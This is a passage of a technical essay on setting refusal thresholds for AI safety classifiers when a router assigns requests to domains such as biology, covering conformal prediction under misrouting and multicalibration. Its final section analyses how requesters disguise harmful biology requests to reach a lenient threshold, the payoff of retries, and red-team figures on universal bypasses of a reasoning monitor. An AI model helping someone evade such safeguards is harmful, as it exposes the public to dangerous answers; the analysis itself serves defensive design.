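| Misrouting rates (biology, ordinary) | Denominator | Standard error of the recovered 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
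| 0%, 0% | 1 | 0.10 points |
| 10%, 5% | 0.85 | 0.11 points |
| 20%, 20% | 0.6 | 0.15 points |
| 40%, 40% | 0.2 | 0.42 points |
| 45%, 45% | 0.1 | 0.84 points |

The router in the running example adds very little noise. If a router were wrong 50% of the time for each group, both routes would contain the same mix of requests, and no amount of data could separate the groups.

Dependence between the errors is a more serious problem. In the correlated case from earlier, where eight of the ten misrouted biology requests score below 0.7, the counts on the two routes become 26.5 and 93.5, and the formula gives 24.1% instead of 30%. The developer would predict a biology miss rate of 0.9% + 0.1 × 24.1% = 3.3%, when the true rate is 8.9%. Most of that gap arises because the prediction also assumes independence when it treats misrouted requests as passing as often as the others. More data would not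 reveal either mistake.

#### What research on noisy labels adds

The mathematics comes from conformal prediction with noisy labels, where the outcome label can be wrong. For example, an annotator may mark a photograph of a dog as a cat, and the method must still produce a list of labels that includes "dog". In the routing problem, the error is in the group rather than in the label "harmful". The same equations apply because a guarantee for each true label has the same form as a guarantee for each true group. But unlike a method that returns a list, a refusal system must choose one threshold for each live request, so the developer still has to account for misrouting after recovering the scores.

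Some of this research suggests that the noise can be ignored. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier with labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. They wanted the classifier's list of possible labels to include the majority's label 90% of the time, and it did so about 93% of the time. Random labelling errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is, so the method makes the lists longer.

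In one of their simulations the noise had the opposite effect, and coverage fell when they relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common class. They note that this error is not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. A router that sends disguised biology requests to the ordinary group makes the same kind of mistake.

Ignoring the noise would also make the biology threshold unsafe. If the developer calibrates it on the 135 requests routed to biology, a third of the sample is ordinary harmful requests, which tend to score higher. A threshold that lets through 1% of this mixture can let through up to 1.5% of the true biology requests in it.

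Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024) correct for the noise instead in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*. They assume that the noisy label depends only on the true label, not on the example's features. A router can't strictly meet this assumption because it computes its output from the text. The inversion needs only the weaker condition that the route and the risk score are independent within each true group, but even this is doubtful when both classifiers depend on the same wording.

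Sesia and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, coverage reaches the target for every true label. To allow for chance variation, their method adds a safety margin that grows with the entries of the inverted matrix and shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's sample size. For the log of 100,000 harmful requests, the margin would be about 2.6 percentage points. That exceeds the 1% target, so the method would refuse everything in the biology group. Bringing the margin below one point would take about 750,000 harmful requests. They also give a version for a matrix known only within confidence limits, which is what an audit provides, but it needs an even larger margin.

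In *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025) study the simplest case, where a known share ε of labels has been replaced at random. Their margin is proportional to (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is 1.5 points without noise and 4.4 points when ε is 50%. They found the margin overcautious in their experiments, where the threshold reached the target without it.

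Inversion therefore seems best suited to narrowing down the thresholds. The developer can use the large log to find a few promising pairs of thresholds, then certify one by counting its misses on a separate labelled sample.

### Using a probability for each request

The procedures so far turn the router's probability into a group or a list of groups. A request with a 45% chance of being about biology and one with a 2% chance may both go to the ordinary route, where the same threshold applies to both.

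Bairaktari and colleagues' method, Kandinsky conformal prediction, works with the probabilities directly. They named it after a painter of overlapping circles, in contrast to Mondrian's separate rectangles. A request has a fractional membership, p, which is its probability of belonging to biology, and its threshold depends on p:

t = p × t_b + (1 − p) × t_o.

If t_b = 0.2 and t_o = 0.5, a request with p = 0.4 gets a threshold of 0.38. When every p is 0 or 1, the method reduces to ordinary calibration within each group.

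To find t_b and t_o, the developer computes p and the risk score S for each harmful calibration request, then picks the two numbers that minimise the average pinball loss. For a refusal threshold, the loss on one request is

α × (S − t) if S ≥ t, and (1 − α) × (t − S) if S < t.

With α = 1%, the pinball loss for a miss is 99 times the loss for a refusal at the same distance from the threshold. If everybody has the same threshold, raising it slightly lowers the loss for each request above it by 0.01 times the increase, and raises the loss for each request below it by 0.99 times the increase. These effects balance when one request in 100 is below the threshold, so minimising the pinball loss finds the threshold with a 1% miss rate. Quantile regression minimises the same loss to fit a formula instead of a single number.

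With two numbers to fit, the balance has to hold for each of them. Changing t_b moves each request's threshold in proportion to p, so at the minimum

(sum of p over the misses) / (sum of p over all requests) ≈ 1%.

The numerator of this fraction is the expected number of biology misses, and the denominator is the expected number of biology requests. Five misses with p = 0.2, for example, count as one expected biology miss. The fraction is therefore the miss rate of the true biology group, even though nobody knows which requests belong to it. The same argument applies to t_o and the ordinary group.

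The published method uses one target for all groups. A developer who wants a 1% target for biology and a 10% target for ordinary requests would have to use 1% for both or adapt the method.

#### What the probabilities must include

The method relies on Corollary 3.4 in the paper, which assumes that the membership probabilities are known exactly. They must also be based on a sufficient statistic for the risk score, which here means information that fully determines it. The full text of the request meets this requirement, but the router's output alone does not.

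In the running example, suppose the developer knows only the route and gives every harmful request on the ordinary route the same probability of being about biology, p = 10/865, or 1.2%. In the correlated case, the lenient threshold lets through 93.5 of these requests, so the developer would estimate 1.1 biology misses when there are really eight. Even with independent errors, the estimate would be one instead of three, because a low-scoring harmful request is more likely than a high-scoring one to be about biology.

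The remedy is to estimate p from both the router's score and the risk score, using requests that reviewers have labelled with their true group. Among the 93.5 requests that pass, p would then average 8/93.5, or 8.6%, and sum to the correct count of 8. With good estimates of p, the method can handle correlated errors that would make the inversion inaccurate.

Errors in p don't all matter equally. If every p is half of what it should be, the top and bottom of the fraction both halve, and the biology miss rate doesn't change. But if p is too low only for disguised requests, the error does real harm, because those requests are the ones that get answered.

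#### How strong the guarantee is

Corollary 3.4 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, each group's miss rate differs from α by at most

(1/π) × [ C√(m/n) + m/n + (1 − α)√(2 ln(4/δ)/n) ],

where π is the group's share of the requests, m is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration requests and C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. (This is the form for α below one half.)

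The factor 1/π appears because the method controls errors over all requests, and the whole deviation could occur in one small group. Biology has a share of 10%, so the factor multiplies the bracket by ten. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) reports a similar dependence when several organisations calibrate one system on their separate data.

The bound is too loose to be useful at a 1% target. With 10,000 harmful requests and δ = 5%, the last term alone allows a deviation of 29 percentage points for biology. Reducing that term to half a point would take about 34 million harmful requests. The theorem shows that the error shrinks at the best possible rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but it doesn't give a number that a developer could publish.

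A second version of the method gives a much tighter bound for the average over calibration sets, but it must solve a new regression for every live request, with that request included in the data. The deviation is then at most m/(n + 1) divided by π. With 9,999 harmful requests, this is 0.2 percentage points for biology, so a developer who aimed for 0.8% could promise 1%. The result still depends on knowing the probabilities.

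#### Tests with estimated probabilities

In their experiments, Bairaktari and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a standard machine-learning model, so the tests go beyond what the theorem covers. They reshuffled the calibration and test data 100 times and measured the average distance, across groups, between each group's error rate and the target.

One test used US census data to predict people's incomes, aiming for equally reliable predictions in each of 31 states without knowing where a person lived. It used data from 10,000 people per state for training, 4,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The Kandinsky method had the smallest average deviation and the smallest gap between the best-served and worst-served states. The gap widened for every method as the number of states grew.

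They also compared two models for estimating which state a person lived in. One used only the income predictor's output and the income itself, and the other used all the census variables. The first gave slightly more even error rates because it had less to learn, but its prediction sets grew as states were added, while the second model's sets stayed about the same size.

The other test was on detecting toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups, each defined by one of eight demographic attributes mentioned in a comment and by whether the comment was toxic. Kandinsky performed best when the calibration set had more than about 500 comments per group on average. With 250 per group, a simpler method that set one threshold for toxic comments and another for the rest did better, though that method didn't improve with more data.

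These results are encouraging for estimated probabilities, but the measure treats an error rate above the target the same as one below it. A developer who has promised "at most 1%" cares only about rates above the target. A 1% target also needs more data, since 500 harmful biology requests would include only about five misses.

### Guarantees around an estimated group

Some newer methods have guarantees that hold despite errors in the estimated group, but those guarantees apply to a different group from the one in the policy. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives each input a low-dimensional position, such as its estimated mixture of topics, and varies the threshold smoothly with that position. Its guarantee applies to inputs near a given estimated position, and the method can estimate how far coverage there falls short of the target.

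Liu and colleagues also prove an exact result when the true positions are known: coverage meets the target within each cluster of inputs that share the same largest topic. When the positions are estimated, the guarantee holds for the estimated clusters. They conclude that estimation error makes the predictions less informative but doesn't compromise coverage. That is correct only for the estimated clusters, as with a guarantee for requests routed to biology. Coverage in the true clusters can still deviate from the target, by an amount that depends on how good the estimates are.

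In a test of SpeedCP on brain scans with a coverage target of 90%, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 88.8% of the scans that a classifier had labelled healthy, and SpeedCP covered 90.2%. A patient with a tumour would want to know the coverage among scans that truly show one, which these figures don't measure.

Two methods from 2026 do without predefined groups. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) learns a few typical score distributions and models each input's scores as a weighted mixture of them. The method converts each score into a percentile of that input's mixture, then applies one threshold to all the percentiles. If the learned mixtures were exactly right, the error rate would be equal in every subgroup defined by the input's features. With imperfect mixtures, the method guarantees only the average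 error rate over everyone, and the gaps between subgroups shrink as the mixtures improve.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, search for groups on which the standard method performs poorly. They calibrate on each group they find and combine the resulting prediction sets, much as a refusal system might apply the strictest plausible threshold. Their guarantee covers the groups that the search finds. Those groups might include harmful biology requests, but a developer could confirm this only by having reviewers label a sample and counting the misses.

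## Overlapping groups and multicalibration

A nurse might ask, in Swahili, how long a dangerous bacterium survives on a hospital bed rail. The request belongs to three groups at once: biology requests, requests in Swahili and requests from health workers. So far, each request has had one true group, chosen by a priority rule if several applied. The alternative is to correct the risk score itself, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm in every group, even when groups overlap.

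### Why combinations of groups run out of data

Ten subjects, 20 languages and five kinds of user make 1,000 combinations. A 1% target needs at least 99 harmful examples in each, or 99,000 in total, but many combinations would have almost none.

Ignoring language is risky too, because a language model's scores can mean different things in different languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy only in English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) cites work by Yao and colleagues in which a single confidence threshold accepted English requests more often than requests in other languages. These findings concern confidence in answers, not risk scores, but a risk classifier built on such a model could have the same problem.

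### Two definitions

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to protect groups of people from biased predictions. For a refusal system, let f(x) be the risk score of request x, read as a probability, and let p*(x) be the true probability that the request is harmful, given everything the system can see. Let C be a list of groups, which may overlap. The score is multiaccurate with tolerance α if

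|E[f(x) − p*(x) | x in S]| ≤ α for every group S in C.

It is multicalibrated if the same holds at every score value v:

|E[f(x) − p*(x) | x in S, f(x) = v]| ≤ α for every group S in C and every v.

The full definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some score values occur too rarely to check. Nobody can observe p*(x) for a single request, but the share of harmful requests in a large enough sample approximates the average of p*(x).

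Suppose every request in a group has a 50% chance of being harmful, and a classifier randomly gives half of them a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. The average score is 0.5, so the classifier is multiaccurate for that group, although each score is off by 0.5 from the request's true probability of harm. Multicalibration rules this out, because half of the requests that scored 0 are harmful.

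Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups on the list C. If half of all biology requests are certainly harmful and the other half certainly harmless, a score of 0.5 for all of them is perfectly calibrated on biology. That score violates multicalibration only if C also includes a group that separates the two halves. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore let C contain every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can pick out, such as any group defined by a combination of four attributes.

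Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve than multicalibration. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* describes a method that takes a single linear regression. The method adds a constant to the score for each group the request belongs to, and chooses the constants that minimise the squared error. At the minimum, changing a group's constant can't reduce the squared error, so the group's average error is zero on the data used to fit the constants.

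### Correcting the score step by step

Multicalibration takes repeated corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct any group and score level whose error exceeds the tolerance. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a greedy version that makes the most valuable correction first:

1. Round the scores to a limited number of levels.
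2. For each group and level, compare the score with the share of labelled requests that are harmful.
3. Find the group and level where the squared difference, multiplied by the share of all requests affected, is largest.
4. Change the score of those requests to the observed share.
5. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is within the tolerance.

Here is an invented case, separate from the running example, in which 1,000 requests all have a score of 0.30.

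| Requests | Number | Harmful | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, in Swahili | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Biology, in other languages | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Other subjects, in Swahili | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Other subjects, in other languages | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The score is right overall, but 45% of the biology requests and 45% of the Swahili requests are harmful. The list C contains three groups: biology, Swahili and all requests. The algorithm corrects biology first because it is the larger of the two groups with errors.

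| Requests corrected | Old score | New score | Fall in squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 400 about biology | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.00900 |
| The 600 still at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00600 |
| The 100 in Swahili now at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.00225 |
| The 100 in Swahili now at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00100 |
| The 300 about biology still at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.00075 |

The correction to 0.20 made the score worse for Swahili requests about other subjects, for which 0.30 had been correct, and a later correction restored it. The algorithm has to repeat its checks because of such side effects. With a tolerance of 0.0005, it stops after these five corrections and leaves 500 requests with a score of 0.20, although 18% of them are harmful.

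The algorithm can't go on forever, because every correction lowers the squared error. If n requests have an average error of δ, adding δ to each of their scores lowers the sum of squared errors by

2δ × nδ − nδ² = nδ².

Each correction lowers the mean squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If the error starts at 0.09 and every correction fixes an error of at least 0.05 in at least 1% of requests, each one lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 3,600. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same argument for noisy estimates. Because each correction lowers the squared error, multicalibration also doesn't reduce accuracy, at least on the data used to make the corrections.

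Guarantees are harder to get on new data, because the algorithm chooses each comparison after seeing the results of earlier ones and can fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the results, a technique borrowed from privacy research. The number of examples their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows steeply as the tolerance shrinks. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) report in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the best possible method needs about 1/ε³ examples for a calibration error of ε, and that standard correction algorithms need at least about 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, that is 1 million and 100 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

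The developer saves the corrections as an ordered list and applies them one at a time to each live request, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. The system can raise a biology request's score from 0.30 to 0.45 only if it recognises the request as biology, so in practice the groups on the list are routed groups.

### When one cut-off is enough

A multicalibrated score can replace separate thresholds when the domains differ only in their base rates. Suppose answering a harmful request costs M, refusing a harmless one costs F, and the request has probability p of being harmful. Refusing is better when p × M is at least (1 − p) × F, or

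p ≥ F / (F + M).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false refusal, the cut-off is 0.2 in every domain. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because p already reflects it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A multicalibrated predictor would give Ashkenazi people higher probabilities on average, but its probabilities would also have to be accurate for people within each population.

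If the domains differ in how much harm a miss does, they need different thresholds. With a calibrated score, the running example's thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 would make sense if, in biology, a miss were four times as bad as a false refusal and, elsewhere, less than half as bad. Correcting p can't account for this difference, because p measures how likely harm is, not how severe.

The system still needs information about the domain, but a probability may be enough. The developer could train one predictor for "harmful and about biology" and another for "harmful and ordinary", multiply each probability by the harm from that kind of miss, and have the system refuse when the total exceeds the expected harm from a false refusal. The system would then refuse a request with a 1% chance of being a dangerous biology question if such a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, even though a router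 would probably classify the request as ordinary.

When a miss is much worse than a false refusal, the score also needs to be more precise than calibration usually makes it. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false refusal, the cut-off is 0.001. A score that may be off by 0.03 can't reliably place a request on the correct side of that cut-off.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee a particular miss rate. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.35 on the corrected scores makes the system refuse all 400 biology requests and answer the other 600. Its miss rate is 0% for biology, 33% for Swahili and 100% for requests in neither group, although every score is accurate to within 0.02. A developer who promises that "at most 1% of harmful biology requests get through" therefore still has to calibrate a threshold on harmful biology requests.

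*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for a variety of fairness constraints, the best decision rule is still a threshold that depends on one number per group, even when the groups overlap. In the example with ten subjects, 20 languages and five kinds of user, the rule would need 35 numbers instead of one for each of the 1,000 combinations. The system would still have to know, or predict, which groups each request belongs to.

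### A bound for predicted groups

If the developer corrects the score for routed groups, it may still be wrong for the true groups. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* gives a limit on that error. Let g be 1 if a request is in the true group and 0 otherwise, let ĝ be the router's version, and let Y be 1 if the request is harmful. The paper measures the two kinds of error as

AE(f, g) = |E[g(f − Y)]|

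ECE(f, g) = E_v |E[g(f − Y) | f = v]|,

where the outer average in the second line is over score values v. AE is the error that multiaccuracy limits, and ECE is the one that multicalibration limits.

The proof starts by splitting the true group's error into the routed group's error and a remainder:

g(f − Y) = ĝ(f − Y) + (g − ĝ)(f − Y).

Taking averages and absolute values gives

AE(f, g) ≤ AE(f, ĝ) + E[|g − ĝ| × |f − Y|].

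The remainder has two upper limits. Since |f − Y| is never more than 1, the remainder is at most the average of |g − ĝ|, which is the router's misclassification rate, err. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the other limit: the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Because |g − ĝ| is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so the remainder is also at most √(MSE × err), where MSE is the mean squared error of the risk score. Therefore

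AE(f, g) ≤ AE(f, ĝ) + min(err, √(MSE × err)).

The same split applies to ECE at each score value. The absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values, so averaging over score values gives the same remainder, and the bound holds with ECE in place of AE.

If err = 0.04 and MSE = 0.09, then √(err × MSE) = 0.06, so err is the smaller limit. If a better risk score lowers MSE to 0.01, the square root falls to 0.02 and becomes the smaller limit. An accurate score therefore makes up for some of the router's mistakes, but only if its MSE is below err.

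The developer can compute the bound without data that link true groups to harm, because the router's misclassification rate and the score's errors can come from separate datasets. If reviewers have labelled requests for both group and harm, the developer can measure the error directly instead.

The paper tests the bound on census records from about 200,000 Californians and on 127,118 chest X-rays. In each test, it hides race, sex or both, predicts them from the remaining data, and corrects a decision tree for the predicted groups. The certified bound is the largest value of the right-hand side over all groups.

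| Prediction | Hidden attribute | Bound before correction | Bound after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from an X-ray | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

### What the certified bounds leave out

These improvements all come from decision trees. The paper also reports results for logistic regression and random forests on the census data, and for a linear model and a neural network on the X-rays. These models were already well calibrated for the predicted groups, so correction hardly improved them. On the X-rays, the uncorrected linear model and neural network had certified bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, both better than the corrected tree's.

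Both models had an error of only about 0.03 for the predicted groups, so most of each model's bound comes from mistakes in predicting race and sex. Correcting the model's scores can do little to reduce that part. In the income test, the prediction of whether someone was a white woman was wrong for 12.2% of people, which could account for nearly all of the remaining 0.13 of the bound.

The larger problem is that AE and ECE are weighted by group size. If a group makes up 5% of traffic, g is 0 for the other 95%, so averaging over all requests divides the group's error by 20. A bound of 0.02 therefore allows an error of up to 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40 within the group.

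A predictor's weighted error on a group cannot exceed the group's share of the population, even if the predictor is wrong about every member. A certified bound of 0.13 therefore guarantees nothing about any group that makes up less than 13% of the population.

Sensitive domains are often much smaller than that. The router in the running example sends 2% of harmless ordinary requests to biology. If nearly all traffic is harmless and ordinary, err is about 0.02, and the remainder is also about 0.02 unless MSE is lower. The bound would be useless for biology if biology made up less than 2% of traffic.

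Some definitions treat small groups better. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error within each group, so α means the same for every group, but small groups need more data. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, prove a guarantee in which the tolerance shrinks with the square root of the group's share. For a 5% group and ε = 0.02, this allows an error of 0.09 inside the group in each score band, instead of 0.40. The greedy algorithm has the same square-root dependence, so with the tolerance of 0.0005 used earlier, a group that made up 1% of requests could keep a typical error of 0.22.

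The paper also proves that correction lowers the bound, but under a demanding condition. The largest ECE in any predicted group after correction must be below the smallest ECE in any predicted group before it, and the MSE must not have risen. For example, if three groups start with ECEs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 and correction brings all three to 0.02, the two worst groups improve greatly, but the condition fails because 0.02 is more than 0.01. If one group starts with no error, no correction can meet the condition. The developer can ignore the condition and compute the bound before and after correction, since both versions use only known quantities.

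### Router probabilities that give correct averages

The bound takes the router as given. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, instead train the group predictor so that it gives correct error rates for the groups. They start from the same ratio that Kandinsky conformal prediction balances when it sets thresholds. Among harmful requests,

P(miss | biology) = E[z × miss] / E[z],

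where z is 1 for a biology request, "miss" is 1 if the system answers, and both are 0 otherwise. As in the Kandinsky method, the router's probability, ẑ, can replace z.

The replacement can be accurate even when the router can't classify individual requests. Suppose half of 200 harmful requests concern biology, but all are worded so vaguely that no classifier can tell which half. A yes-or-no router would get about 100 wrong. Giving each request ẑ = 0.5 yields the correct total of 100 biology requests. If the system answers 20 of the 200, the estimated miss rate for biology is 10 / 100 = 10%, which is correct if 10 of those 20 concern biology.

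If 18 of the 20 are about biology, the true miss rate is 18% and the estimate is still 10%. So ẑ must be right on average both over all requests and over the requests the system answers. This is multiaccuracy again, applied to the router's probabilities instead of the risk score. Diana and colleagues train ẑ to minimise its squared error while requiring the ratio to be correct for every classifier someone might use later. For a refusal system, these classifiers could correspond to all the pairs of thresholds the developer is considering.

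They argue that this is generally much easier than accurate classification, and cite earlier studies in which a proxy trained only to classify people correctly gave substantially biased audits. They also prove that the true probability of group membership given the observable features is a perfect proxy if membership and the outcome are independent given those features. This independence holds whenever the features fully determine membership or the outcome.

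The condition is plausible for the group "biology", because the text of a request usually shows whether it belongs to the group. It may not hold for the group "sent by a nurse", because the same question about a lethal dose could be legitimate from a nurse and harmful from someone else. If the text doesn't reveal who is asking, membership and harm remain linked, and even the best possible estimate of the probability can give the wrong miss rate for nurses.

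### Multicalibration for language models

Work on language models has mostly used multicalibration to predict whether an answer is correct. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) started this line of work by correcting a confidence score on topics where it was miscalibrated, without changing the language model.

Fedorova and colleagues found that correcting a predictor's confidence by topic can still leave large errors within a topic. They examined Qwen3-8B's computer-security answers to which a topic-corrected predictor had given between 70% and 80% confidence. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the remaining answers.

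They therefore added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and another language model assigned the labels. Across four sets of questions, this lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting for topics alone. The calibration error within topics stayed about the same, so the gain came from distinguishing between answers on the same topic. The extra groups also lowered the squared error in detecting unsafe responses, a task closer to what a refusal system's risk score is used for.

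Calibration can't help if the score doesn't separate good cases from bad ones. Grimbly studied seven models on exam questions translated into 16 African languages, including Swahili. The models' confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. A model held to its English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibrating each language separately didn't raise that share, because it changed the confidence values but not their order.

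Difficulty may explain part of this gap. When Grimbly compared the African-language results with only the hardest English questions, chosen to match the lower accuracy, the gap almost disappeared. Whatever the cause, if a risk score in Swahili barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, a calibrated version will score most of them near the base rate. With a single cut-off, the system will then answer or refuse nearly all of them. Multicalibration can do better if other groups on the list, such as topics, add information. Otherwise, the developer needs a better classifier.

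### Whether correction is necessary

The most thorough comparison suggests that many models don't need multicalibration. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables, images and text, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. They compared the results with no correction and with simple methods such as isotonic regression, which ignores groups and fits one increasing curve from scores to probabilities. The figures below are calibration errors for the worst-calibrated group.

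| Model and data | No correction | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Support vector machine, medical survey | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Models that were calibrated overall tended to be calibrated within groups too, and correcting them brought little or no benefit. Correction helped more for poorly calibrated models, such as support vector machines, and for larger image and text models, where the Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases.

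The toxic-comment classifier most resembles a safety filter. Its groups included comments that mention Muslims or Black people. Multicalibration helped, but isotonic regression helped more, probably because fitting one curve to all the data overfits less than correcting many small groups. On product reviews, multicalibration was clearly better, though accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why training alone can be enough. If a small network could find a group where the predictions were wrong, a larger network could incorporate a correction for that group and lower its loss. A large network with the lowest possible loss would therefore have no such groups. Hansen and colleagues caution that this theory assumes an idealised training process. Their largest model had 90 million parameters, so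 their results may not carry over to today's much larger safety classifiers.

Correction also takes data away from training. On mortgage data, the worst group's calibration was best when Hansen and colleagues reserved 40% of the training data for correction, but accuracy was about two percentage points higher, and at its best, when they reserved 10%. The algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings, and bad settings could leave a model worse than before.

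Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse a newer approach that rounds the scores only at the end, instead of after every correction. Each correction step trains a model that receives the previous score as an extra input. They prove that this can produce a multicalibrated score, but it still needs extra data because each step needs a more flexible model.

A developer can therefore start by measuring the calibration error in each group on labelled requests, try isotonic regression, and use multicalibration only if some group is still poorly calibrated. None of these steps protects a group missing from the list. Hansen and colleagues point out that any imperfect predictor fails on at least one group, the cases it gets wrong. Harmful requests written to look harmless come close to being that group, and a developer can add them to the list only if some rule can recognise them.

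## Requesters who seek the lenient threshold

The 10% misrouting rate in the running example describes harmful biology requests as people happened to word them. Someone who wants the lenient threshold looks for wording that the router gets wrong, and can reuse it once they find it. Their misrouting rate is then close to 100%, regardless of the rate the audit measured.

When people making harmful biology requests get the lenient threshold, their chance of getting an answer rises from 3.9% to 30%, the share of such requests that pass it. They can also try again after a refusal. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

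| Tries | Strict route, 1% each | Lenient route, 30% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 83% |
| 20 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 87% | Almost 100% |

Real tries are not fully independent, because similar wordings tend to fail together. But a 30% pass rate may be too low. At the 80% pass rate of the correlated case, at least one of two independent tries succeeds 96% of the time.

A stricter audit can make it take longer to find a wording that gets the lenient threshold, but it can't rule out that one exists. A router that passes the 299-request test may still misroute one request in 200, and the requester needs only one wording that it misroutes. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that choose between language models and found that people can steer them on purpose.

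### When disguise pays

Let V be the value of an answer to the requester, s and l the pass rates on the strict and lenient routes, and c the cost of disguising the request. The cost includes the effort and any loss from a less useful answer, since a disguised question may have to leave out details. Plain wording is worth sV on average, and a disguise is worth lV − c. The requester therefore disguises the request when

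V(l − s) > c.

In the running example, l − s is 29 percentage points, so a requester gains from a disguise if its cost, c, is less than 29% of V. If c is 5% of V and s is 1%, l must be at most 6% to remove that gain. This limit depends on the requester's situation.

| Situation, with s = 1% and an effort worth 5% of V | Highest l at which disguise doesn't pay |
| --- | --- |
| One try, and the disguise always misleads the router | 6% |
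| The disguise misleads the router half the time | 11% |
| The answer to a disguised request is worth 20% less | 7.5% |
| The same effort buys five independent tries | 2.1% |
| Success is worth ten times as much, for the same effort | 1.5% |

Making the answer less useful helps the developer only slightly, because the requester bears that loss only when the system answers. The last row is the most worrying because the permitted gap shrinks towards zero as V grows, so deterrence is weakest against the determined people the strict threshold is meant to stop.

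Red-team results from OpenAI give a rough idea of the effort involved. For GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the reasoning monitor let through. They submitted 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132 as misses, or one for every 16 hours of work. In a separate campaign of 1,375 hours, testers found six universal bypasses (ones that worked on all six test requests), or one for every 229 hours.

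The 132 confirmed misses out of 279 reports don't give a miss rate, because testers reported only cases they thought the monitor had missed. Testers also differed greatly in skill, which the average hours don't show. OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups found universal bypasses faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. Reusing a bypass further reduces the effort per request. Spread over 1,000 requests, 229 hours is about 14 minutes each, and someone who receives the bypass from another person needs almost no effort. The tests used earlier Codex models, and OpenAI said it would patch the gaps.

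The UK AI Security Institute also tested the monitor and, in about ten hours, developed a bypass that succeeded on 77.8% of test requests when allowed 200 tries at each. If the tries were independent, an average success rate of 0.75% per try would be enough to produce that result. A monitor can therefore stop more than 99% of tries and still offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

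### Choosing thresholds before the requester responds

The developer sets the thresholds first, and requesters respond to them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this order of moves as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and changes the input only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants the decision to be right for the original input. In one of the paper's examples, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, and parents respond by buying books that nobody reads.

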